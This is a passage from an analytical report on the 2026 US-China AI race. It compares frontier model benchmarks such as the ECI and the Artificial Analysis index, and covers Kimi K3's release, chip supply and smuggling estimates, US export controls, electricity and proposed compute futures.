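That average used scores up to December 2025. In the Epoch AI table from August 2026, the leading American models were GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 161.0. The leading Chinese models were Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max at 153.2 and GLM-5.2 at 152.7. The first American model to reach Qwen3.7-Max's level was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at 153.4. It came out on November 18, 2025, six months before Qwen3.7-Max, which came out on May 19, 2026.

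How many months a difference in points represents depends on how fast the frontier is moving. Epoch AI found that the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A seven-point gap takes six months to cover at the faster rate and 14 months at the slower one. If progress speeds up, a follower that stays seven points behind is fewer months behind, while one that stays six months behind falls further behind in points. The same chart can therefore show a gap that is steady in months but widening in points.

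Converting points to months is imprecise. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models have trailed closed ones since January 2026 by an average of four months and 8 points. At 14 points a year, 8 points would take nearly seven months to gain. Epoch AI likens the 8 points to the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI more than eight months. The scores also change as new test results come in. Between two editions of the table, DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 144.6 to 146.6 and GPT-5.1 fell slightly, though neither model had changed. Two points equal nearly two months at the usual pace, so I would not trust any of these estimates to the nearest month.

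### The same models on different tests

The Intelligence Index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis is simpler than the ECI. It is a weighted average of test scores, with a quarter of the weight each on knowledge work, coding, science and general abilities, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Most of the material is English text. The firm replaces tests as models master them, and this can change the gap between two models even when the models stay the same:

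| Date in 2026 | Index version | American model | Chinese model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 30 | 4.0 | GPT-5.5: 60 | Kimi K2.6: 54 | 6 |
| June 16 | 4.1 | GPT-5.5: 55 | Kimi K2.6: 43 | 12 |
| July 24 | 4.1 | Claude Opus 5: 61 | Kimi K3: 57 | 4 |
| September | 4.3.2 | Claude Opus 5: 51 | Kimi K3: 44 | 7 |

The April scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) and the June ones from Artificial Analysis (2026). The gap between GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 doubled when the tests changed. The gap between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 also nearly doubled between Artificial Analysis' July scores and those in its *Claude Opus 5 vs Kimi K3*. One likely reason is that strong models get similar scores on easy tests, as they did on CAISI's mathematics problems. Another is that developers have had time to train for well-known tests, and Chinese developers may have done more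 of this or gained more from it. If either explanation is right, China appears to catch up between test changes partly because the tests are getting old.

The September scores probably understate the gap between the countries, because Opus 5 was no longer the top American model. On September 1, Artificial Analysis scored Claude Fable 5.1 at 66 and Opus 5 at 63 on an earlier version of the index. None of these scores covers Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro. By November the index had reached version 5.0.1, and Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* was comparing the two countries on a separate "Progress Index". That index uses item response theory, as Epoch AI and CAISI do.

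### Kimi K3 and the "erased" lead

The clearest example of these disagreements came a month before Trump's remarks. On July 16, 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish its weights on July 27. Gordon (2026) reported that the company said K3 performed "competitively" with Fable 5, then the most advanced widely available model.

Kimi K3 entered Arena's ranking for front-end code in first place. In this ranking, people judge web pages that the models have built. Kimi K3 scored 1,679, ahead of Fable 5 at 1,631 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,618, according to Counterpoint Research (2026). With a 48-point lead, voters should prefer its pages to Fable 5's about 57% of the time. That lead is slightly larger than the American lead that Stanford HAI treated as negligible in March, so anyone who accepts that the gap had closed then has little reason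 to consider Kimi K3's win significant.

Moonshot reported results on 35 benchmarks that it chose itself. By scaling01's count, Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. The selection favored vision tasks and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools. Together these made up 24 of the 35 benchmarks. None covered cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and scaling01 saw no serious test of mathematics.

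Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said that America's commanding lead was "gone". The article was more careful than its headline, saying that Kimi K3 had caught up with models that had defined the frontier "just weeks ago" and that OpenAI and Anthropic had newer systems on the way. On the day Kimi K3 was released, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) had warned that early benchmarks and viral demonstrations might overstate how reliable the model was in real work. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at "a matter of weeks".

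There was some basis for "weeks". On July 17, Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3 a score of 57, third behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. That placed it between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which were released seven and five weeks before it. But American scores had risen slowly that spring, so a small change in Kimi K3's score would have changed the lag a lot. At 55 points, it would have tied with GPT-5.5, which was 12 weeks older.

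The lag was much longer on the ECI. Using early results from Epoch AI and Moonshot, scaling01 calculated an unofficial score of 155.5. This was between the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, and implied a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Trend lines through each country's best models showed a lag of 6.1 months on the ECI and 2.9 months on the Artificial Analysis index.

The choice of tasks explains much of the difference. According to scaling01, agentic work and short coding problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index at the time. Kimi K3 was very good at these, and came first on a test of automating office software. The ECI calculation included factual recall, chess puzzles and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which Kimi K3 was behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. Kimi K3's ECI was 155.5, while a typical model with its Artificial Analysis score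 would have an ECI of about 158. This suggests that Kimi K3 was weaker in general than at the work Artificial Analysis emphasized, though the margin of error is wide enough that the difference could be chance.

The blogger datamager also used item response theory, but with a different collection of benchmarks, and found the smallest gap yet between open and closed models, with Kimi K3 at 1,846 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,900.

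Some critics suspected that Kimi K3 was better at tests than at work. Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, compared some Chinese developers' approach to schools that teach pupils to pass exams, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* (Ji and Pedone, 2026) reported that Moonshot itself acknowledged a "noticeable gap in user experience". The best evidence against the suspicion is that Kimi K3 ranked second, behind Fable 5, on a private Artificial Analysis test of long office projects, whose questions Moonshot could not have studied. However, Artificial Analysis found that Kimi K3 took about 2.5 times as long per task as Fable 5. It was also more prone to inventing answers than Kimi K2.6, with a hallucination rate of 51%, up from 39%.

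thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, makes the most useful observation about the episode, which is that the model's preliminary ECI was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. Kimi K3 was a good model that arrived about when the trend predicted, and its unusual size may account for much of the improvement over its predecessors. China's place near the top of the rankings also depended heavily on this one model. In July, GLM-5.2 scored six points lower on the Artificial Analysis index, and in August an update to DeepSeek V4 Pro only drew level with GLM-5.2, according to scores that Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, cited.

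By the time Trump spoke on August 19, Anthropic had released Opus 5 and the American lead on that index had grown from three points to four. The headline about an erased lead was wrong on the two main indexes, but China was not far behind. Trump's administration did not act as if it were, either. DW reported that in July he had threatened to block American access to Chinese models in a dispute over whether their developers had copied American ones.

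### What developers and experts say

DeepSeek is one of the few developers to have given an explicit estimate. In its April technical paper on V4, it wrote that the model trailed the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). A company that wants customers and investors has a reason to play down its lag, so this estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. It overlaps with the four-to-14-month range in Epoch AI's data, and its upper end is two months below CAISI's estimate of eight months for the same model.

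Before Kimi K3, American AI leaders and policymakers took comfort in estimates that the US led by six to 12 months, according to Axios. American developers have reasons to describe the lead as either long or short. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, and a long lead would help justify their valuations. A short lead would strengthen their case when they ask Washington to act against Chinese competitors. One commentator quoted by Axios argued that their chief executives would be unlikely to lobby against open-weight models unless they saw them as a serious threat. Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong and benefits from reports that it has caught up.

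In April, Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, estimated that the United States led by about seven months. McGuire attributes part of the lead to American restrictions on chip sales and argues that closing the loopholes could extend it to years. The estimate suits this argument because it can be used as evidence both that the controls work and that more are needed. But it also matches Epoch AI's average, and two colleagues who wrote alongside McGuire agreed that the United States was ahead. One of them, Michael Horowitz, thought that the race to put AI to use mattered more.

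McGuire also suggested that the gap might be widening, because American companies use AI to speed up the development of their next models, which would help the company with the best models most. He cited the large gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 over earlier models. The trends that scaling01 fitted in July are consistent with a widening gap. Anthropic was gaining 25 ECI points a year, or 18 without Mythos Preview, while Moonshot was gaining 14.

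The evidence that the gap is widening is weaker than it looks. Each company's trend depends on a handful of models, and scaling01's trend lines had Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on the ECI. Chinese developers can also use AI to build AI. If they get the same help from it six months later than American companies, they will fall further behind in points but stay six months behind in time. The lag in months would grow only if American companies had an advantage that Chinese ones could not reproduce later, such as much more compute for running experiments.

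The disagreement also involves two questions. One is how long ago American models had the ability that Chinese models have now. The other is how long Chinese models will take to reach the current American level, which requires a forecast. On the first question, scaling01 put Kimi K3 about five months behind. On the second, the projected Chinese trend line reached the estimated level of Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after that model's announcement, with a range of about nine to 14 months. Someone who thinks the gap is widening will naturally give the second kind of answer, which will sound like a much larger lead.

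### Models that the public cannot use

Unreleased models complicate the count. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but gave access only to selected partners. Its employees had been using a version since February 24. An estimate by scaling01 puts the model's ECI at about 161, with a range of 158 to 166. The first public model in Epoch AI's table to reach that level was GPT-5.5 Pro, on April 23. If the estimate is right, counting from internal use instead of public release would make the American date two months earlier, and the lag for a Chinese model that later reached that level would be two months longer.

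This would not affect the lag of Kimi K3, which was well below Mythos Preview and matched American models from February and March. It would matter for estimating the best American model's total lead. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, pointed out that the rankings in which Kimi K3 did well left out Mythos.

Even public American models are sometimes hard to score. According to Artificial Analysis, Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5, with extra safeguards. When the safeguards flagged a request, a weaker model could answer instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on about 8% of tasks in the Artificial Analysis index, so Fable 5's score may understate what the underlying model can do. In mid-June, Fable 5 was temporarily unavailable, which reduced the top score among available American models from 60 to 56.

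In July, the blogger scaling01 argued that American companies were holding back stronger models because the law on releasing them was uncertain. Later releases gave this some support. Opus 5 appeared within eight days of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Fable 5.1 within seven weeks, and Moonshot's announcement probably didn't prompt either release. The blogger also thinks longer American safety testing could add another month to the true gap.

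Chinese companies may also have stronger unreleased models. Moonshot must have finished training Kimi K3 before July 16, but outsiders do not know when, or what else it had by then. Anthropic published the date its staff got Mythos Preview. Comparing the date an American model entered internal use with the date a Chinese model was publicly released will therefore exaggerate the lag. A somewhat larger American lead is still the better guess because the known unreleased models are American, but they are known partly because American companies disclose more.

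## Chips, data centers and electricity

"Way ahead" describes the US position in computing hardware better than its position in models. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap in the output of new chips is even wider. But China adds far more electricity generating capacity each year than the United States does.

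Most of these estimates are in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the processing power of one H100, an Nvidia GPU that first shipped in 2022, so a chip that performs half as many operations per second counts as half.

### Who has the chips

Epoch AI based the 72% and 10% figures on customs records and added the chips that China makes for itself. The figures measure where chips arrive, regardless of who owns them. Epoch AI also tracks purchases by large companies, and from these it found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5%, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies.

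Smuggling explains much of the difference between 5% and 10%. The ownership figure excludes smuggled chips, which made up another 3% of the world's compute by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's middle estimate. Including them would raise China's share to a little over 8%. The share would be about 6.5% with Epoch AI's lowest estimate of smuggling and 12.5% with its highest, which would still leave the US with a very large lead.

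China's share also looks bigger when measured by power instead of speed. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which uses the same ownership data, puts it at about 11%. If both figures are right, Chinese-owned chips need roughly twice as much electricity as everyone else's to do the same amount of computing.

The United States hosts 5,427 data centers, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), but this count is a less useful measure because data centers differ enormously in size and many have nothing to do with AI. Lists of known AI supercomputers are incomplete because China discloses little about its own. Federal Reserve staff used such a list and warned that its figures for China were lower bounds (Federal Reserve, 2026).

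Satellite images can fill some of the gaps. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100-equivalents, 170 megawatts of power for its computers and a cost of $6.4 billion. The estimates combine satellite images with company disclosures, the efficiency of the chips the center probably uses and a model of how much power its cooling equipment can support. Its computing capacity is 7% of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. Colossus 2 would therefore have nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, about as many as China had bought legally or made for itself by the end of 2025.

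Figures on spending are rougher. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a post on Introl's company blog, repeats a Goldman Sachs projection that Chinese internet companies would invest $70 billion in data centers in 2026. That is about 7% of worldwide AI capital spending, which Epoch AI puts at close to $1 trillion a year. China's real share is probably higher, because the projection covers only internet companies, but nobody has suggested that China and the US spend similar amounts.

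### Nvidia and Huawei

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips and the usual test of whether China can do without American ones. Epoch AI compared it with Nvidia:

| | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2025 | 4.5 million | 800,000 |
| AI chips in 2026 (estimate) | 5.9 million | 1.5 million |
| 2026 output in H100-equivalents | 23 million | 880,000 |
| Chips compared | B300 | Ascend 950 |
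| Peak speed at 4-bit precision, in quadrillions of operations per second | 13.5 | 2 |
| Memory bandwidth, in terabytes per second | 8 | 4 |
| Approximate price | $40,000 | $20,000 (assumed) |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each does about a seventh as much computing. Huawei's chips therefore provide less than 4% of the total computing power that Nvidia's do. The upper end of Epoch AI's margin of error is 6%.

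Epoch AI based its Huawei figure on the supply of memory. An AI chip needs memory next to its processor, and the best kind, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), is scarce in China. Epoch estimated how many chips Huawei could finish with each source of memory: 750,000 with a slower type, 430,000 with foreign HBM from stockpiles and smuggling in 2025, 240,000 with Chinese HBM and 80,000 with newly smuggled HBM. The exact mix is uncertain, but the total matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's plans.

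Memory limits China's production of AI chips more than processors do. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecasts that SMIC, China's main chipmaker, could process 45,000 wafers a month on its advanced production lines by the end of 2025 and 80,000 by 2027. It estimates that making millions of Huawei's processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, would take at most 20,000 wafers a month. But Huawei cannot sell these dies as AI chips without high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls on it took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to use up this stockpile in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

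After that, the weakness of each chip matters more. US controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China. SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, while the process for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million. Even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch AI projects that Huawei's 2030 output will be only 12 to 18% of what it expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

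Huawei does better with whole systems than with single chips. Its CloudMatrix connects 384 chips into one fast network, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reports that CloudMatrix outperforms the Nvidia system but uses four times the power. Huawei's chips are also competitive on memory bandwidth per dollar, which matters for running trained models. But its software is much less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

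Comparing only two companies leaves out Google as well as Chinese designers such as Cambricon and Alibaba. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped enough of Google's own AI chips to equal 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is more than twice Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's whole year.

The American lead depends on the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes most of the chips in the world's AI data centers, including Nvidia's. A crisis over Taiwan would therefore hurt the United States too, though Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to a disruption of the chip supply as the American economy.

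### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of the country's AI compute. If the upper figure is right, most of China's AI compute at the end of 2025 had been smuggled in.

Epoch AI estimated smuggling in two ways. First, it listed chips reported missing in indictments and news investigations, a total of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. The adjustment for undetected cases matters most and has the least evidence behind it. Epoch AI's middle guess, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion, is that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, but it allows for anything from 10% to 80%. Second, it multiplied the number of dealers that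 reporters found in China by how much each seemed to sell. The first method gave a middle estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second gave 700,000. The agreement is reassuring, though both calculations relied on some of the same news reports.

Trade statistics also suggest smuggling on a large scale. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates the power of the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China at more than 1.5 gigawatts, nearly nine times the figure for Horinger. It also identifies at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026, when the average price of servers on these routes jumped to between $350,000 and $450,000, far more than an ordinary server costs. Trade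 records never match perfectly, because China lists where goods were made and Taiwan lists where it sends them. SemiAnalysis sells data on this subject, but the jump in price is hard to explain without AI chips.

None of these figures includes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A developer in Beijing can train a model on Nvidia GPUs in Malaysia without importing any chips, and this was generally legal until November 2026. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a supercomputer's location does not determine who uses it. National shares therefore understate the computing power that Chinese developers can use. They also overstate what American developers can use, since some of the machines in the US serve foreign customers. Nobody has published a good estimate of how large these errors are.

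### How the export controls work

A company must apply for a license to send China a chip that exceeds technical thresholds set by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS and other agencies decide on the application under a review policy. They refuse nearly every application if the policy is a "presumption of denial", but can approve a sale that meets their conditions if it is "case-by-case review".

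The controls on advanced AI chips began in October 2022, and BIS tightened them a year later. Since November 2023, they have also covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so selling these chips to a subsidiary in Singapore requires a license just as selling them to its parent in Shenzhen does. The Biden administration then added a rule that required licenses for exports to much of the world. The Trump administration said in early 2025 that it would not enforce this rule but did not repeal it, and exporters became unsure whether the older requirement for Chinese subsidiaries still applied. BIS (2026) confirmed on May 31, 2026 that it did, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.

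Trump has both tightened and loosened the rules on chip sales to China. In April 2025 his administration began to require licenses for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to stay under the export-control thresholds. It lifted the restriction in July, but Beijing then restricted imports. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200, which has the same processor as the H100 but more memory. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by moving such chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

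The rule requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The buyer must screen its customers, and the applicant must list any remote users based in China or owned by a Chinese parent. The US government also takes a 25% fee. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips were still not for sale to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators in April, "We are not selling our best chips to China under any circumstance," according to the Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn’t sending China ‘best chips’ despite Chinese demand* (2026).

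### Why few H200s reached China

Three months after the January rule, China had received no H200s. Lutnick said Beijing had not let companies buy the chips because it wanted to keep their investment "focused on their own domestic industry", according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Secretary says Nvidia still hasn't sold any H200 AI GPUs* (2026). But Nvidia said in March that it had orders and licenses for several Chinese customers. The Standard's *Nvidia has not yet sold its H200 AI chips to China* described disagreements over terms in both countries.

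The US side may have caused part of the delay. In April, Tom's Hardware relayed reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, was reviewing every application personally. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* later reported that Kessler was pressing staff to approve sales faster. Both reports could be accurate if they describe different months.

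On July 14 Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Two days after Trump's crypto event in August, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that China had let in the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company's American license apparently covers up to 100,000 chips, but most must stay outside mainland China. Washington's overall limit is much higher. James had reported earlier in the year that it lets Nvidia sell China up to half as many H200s as it sells in the United States.

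In September Lutnick said that China had not "really taken it up". This was a fair description of the quantities, but it is misleading if it suggests that Chinese companies did not want the chips. Lutnick himself said in April that their government was stopping them from buying, and large-scale smuggling is hard to explain without strong demand.

### The November rule

But on November 16, as Trump set off to meet Xi in Shenzhen, the administration tightened export controls with a rule aimed at Chinese companies' use of data centers abroad. It took effect on November 19, the day of the meeting. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main changes. Exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips to a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. They also need one to send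 such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers likely smuggling routes, unless the buyer has an American parent. Other provisions make it harder for factories abroad to treat a Chinese designer's chip as exempt.

The rule does not cover systems for online retailers and social media companies, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Korea Times. The Commerce Department said these systems did not pose the same threat. But Alibaba, an online retailer, and ByteDance, the social media company that owns TikTok, both develop leading AI models. How much the rule restricts them will depend on whether officials can tell a system that recommends videos from one that trains a chatbot.

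BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation. Lutnick was under pressure over the smuggling at the time. CBS News' *Lutnick should have prevented the diversion of sensitive Nvidia AI chips* reported that critics were asking whether his ties to Chinese companies and friendship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had contributed to a lack of oversight of Nvidia's chip sales. Huang had resigned the week before over an affair with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that could not account for tens of thousands of Nvidia GPUs. He was back in the job by early December. Reuters noted that Trump often takes or threatens tough action on technology before he meets Xi, so the timing may also have had a diplomatic purpose. The meeting was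 still warm despite the dispute, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Nvidia responded quickly by telling its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and data center operators with Chinese tenants began trying to sell their chips, according to press reports that Nanos and colleagues cite. But Chinese companies could still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad, Nanos and colleagues wrote in December.

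### Do the controls protect the American lead?

Supporters of the controls point to how much computing power China would gain from imported chips. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's figures support this, putting Huawei's output at no more than about a million H100-equivalents a year through 2028. It is much harder to believe the Council article's claim that Huawei's output would still be less than half of Nvidia's even after a hundredfold increase by 2027. A hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be 88 million H100-equivalents, nearly four times what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce this year.

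Opponents such as Huang reply that a ban shuts American companies out of a huge market and pushes China to develop its own chips. They can point to some progress. Huawei's production has nearly doubled in a year. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train new ones. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic chips, though Cunningham treats that claim as an open question in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. The effect of a ban could also plausibly grow, because Chinese developers who must use Huawei's chips find faults in its software, which Huawei can then fix.

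Some in Washington go further and want to sell China more chips to "lock in" its dependence on American technology. The House Select Committee on China (2025) answered that China was less independent than Huawei implied, since the key parts of its leading chip came from Taiwan and South Korea. The H200 episode is a better answer, because Beijing held back purchases to protect its own industry when Washington offered a stronger chip. American companies cannot lock in China's dependence if Beijing limits what Chinese companies buy. The episode also suggests that China would now pursue self-reliance even if the controls ended, although the earlier controls may be why it no longer trusts American suppliers.

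The self-reliance argument is also stronger against some controls than others. A ban on finished GPUs creates customers for Huawei, but bans on lithography machines and HBM make it harder for Huawei to supply them. Epoch AI's forecasts depend mainly on these latter bans. On present evidence, the controls have kept China short of compute, even though smugglers and foreign data centers supplied a large part of what they were meant to withhold. The controls will probably keep China short until at least 2030.

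### Electricity

China has far less trouble powering its chips than getting them. In 2025 it added more than 500 gigawatts of generating capacity, most of it solar and wind, while the United States added a little over 50. Power plants that opened in the United States in 2023 had typically applied for a grid connection nearly five years earlier.

Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese electricity cost an average of $90.70 per megawatt-hour in 2022 and $56 in some regions in 2025. These figures exaggerate the fall because they compare a national average with prices in the cheapest regions, but $56 is well below the roughly $80 that American industrial customers paid on average in 2024.

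Cheap power cannot make up for a shortage of chips, however. If Horinger's computers ran at full power all year, they would use about 1.5 million megawatt-hours. That would cost $83 million at $56 per megawatt-hour, or about 1.3% of what the site cost to build, and $135 million at $90.70. The difference is small compared with the price of the chips, so the price of power matters less than whether a data center can get enough of it, and how soon. The US is at a disadvantage in supplying power quickly and in sufficient quantity, which is one reason American companies have begun to generate their own.

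On August 19, Trump described this as a problem he had solved. He said companies were building their own power plants, were getting approvals in "two- and three-week" periods, and would feed the surplus into the grid. Some companies do generate their own power. SpaceX's AI business, for example, uses gas turbines at its data centers around Memphis.

The approval times are doubtful if they are meant to cover the whole process. A gas plant needs an air pollution permit, usually from a state or local agency that the president does not control, and federal law allows up to a year for a large plant's permit once the application is complete. In 2025 the health department in Memphis took about six months to approve 15 turbines at the first Colossus site. Trump may have meant only a federal agency's part, which might take two or three weeks. Even with quick approval, a plant can be delayed because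 buyers of large gas turbines have had to wait years for delivery.

A plant can sell surplus power to the grid only if it has a connection that can carry power outward. Getting one involves the same kind of studies and queues that companies build their own plants to avoid. Some companies will get one, and their spare power could help other customers when demand is high. A plant without such a connection helps other customers only by keeping the data center's demand off the grid.

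### Why the lead in models is smaller

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, but its best models are only about half a year ahead. Rapid growth in the field explains part of this difference. Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and at that rate a sevenfold gap is about 20 months of growth. That is still much longer than the lag in models, but the mismatch is smaller than it first appears.

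A developer also needs only enough compute for its own models. Epoch AI says that training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of AI chips, and that China has had that many for some time. By its middle estimate, China's smuggled chips alone provide about as much compute as xAI, a leading American developer, had at the end of 2025. In the United States, a large share of the compute belongs to companies that use it for other things, and several frontier developers divide much of the rest. Because neither country puts all its chips into one model, national totals are an imperfect guide to the quality of each country's best model.

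Extra compute also brings diminishing returns. As a rough rule, each doubling of training compute improves a model by a similar amount, so a developer with eight times as much compute gains only three such improvements. A trailing developer can save compute by using methods that others have already discovered, or by training on the outputs of a stronger model, which is called distillation. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* gives distillation as one reason the American lead in models is "mere months".

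The extra chips are more useful after a model is finished. A company needs compute for every question its customers ask and every agent it runs, so serving ten times as many people takes roughly ten times as many chips, whether or not its model is better than a rival's.

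## Computing power as "digital oil"

A jump in the price of compute can hurt AI companies badly. The CFTC is considering a market that would let them insure against one by trading compute futures, contracts that pay out according to the future rental price of AI chips. Discussing this market at the White House on August 19, 2026, CFTC chairman Michael Selig said "Some call it digital oil" and added that America must dominate these markets to win the AI race, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Donald Trump Speaks to Technology Leaders at the White House* (2026). Compute futures could make some data centers cheaper to finance, but they would do little to decide which country leads in AI.

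Selig went further in a written statement about the same policy: "America cannot win the AI race without a robust derivatives market for compute." Markets Media's *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing Compute Derivatives* (2026) also quotes him comparing compute with the commodities that powered the industrial economy.

The phrase "some call it" was accurate, because the comparison came from the industry that hopes to trade compute. In May, Terry Duffy, chief executive of the exchange company CME Group, called compute "the new oil of the 21st century" when announcing plans for compute futures, Markets Media reported. CME earns fees on each contract and already runs the main American market for oil futures. Its product page, *The new currency for the AI economy*, compares compute to currency instead. Trump told Texans that data centers could be "bigger than oil", according to The Next Web's *‘Data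 centres could be bigger than oil’*, but he was talking about the size of the industry, not about trading its output.

### The policy behind the phrase

On August 19 the CFTC asked the public how exchanges should handle derivatives based on compute. Reuters' *US CFTC seeks comment on compute derivatives as AI demand grows* (2026) described this as an early step toward setting rules. The lawyers Larsen, Littman and colleagues pointed out in *Great Question. Let’s Break It Down* (2026) that the request itself proposes no rules. The public had until October 20 to reply, according to Baker Botts' *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing of Compute Derivatives* (2026).

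According to the law firm Orrick (2026), Selig presented the request as part of the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan had recommended improving the financial market for compute so that startups and academics could use it on a large scale. According to the plan, buyers often had to sign long contracts with the biggest cloud companies, which few startups or universities could afford. Selig described this fairly modest proposal to help small customers as necessary for beating China.

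The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) is much more cautious than its chairman. It repeats the plan's language about a race for global dominance, but says compute may not yet have the qualities a futures market usually needs. These are standardization, enough trading, and fungibility, which means that any unit can replace any other, like bushels of the same grade of wheat. The CFTC also believes that most of the money changes hands in private deals at undisclosed prices, and that the largest companies may be able to move prices. Selig approved the document, and his is the only vote listed in the voting summary. His two positions are compatible if he thinks the market is both essential and unready, but then the United States has been leading in AI without something he considers essential.

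Several exchanges planned contracts on computing power without waiting for the CFTC. CME plans to use price indexes from Silicon Data, a company that tracks GPU prices. Intercontinental Exchange (ICE) plans dollar-denominated contracts with the index company Ornn. A third exchange, Architect, is developing a contract on another benchmark, according to *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* (Chmiel, 2026). Nodal Exchange joined them on September 3 with a plan based on prices from Compute Desk, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

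### How the index and the contract work

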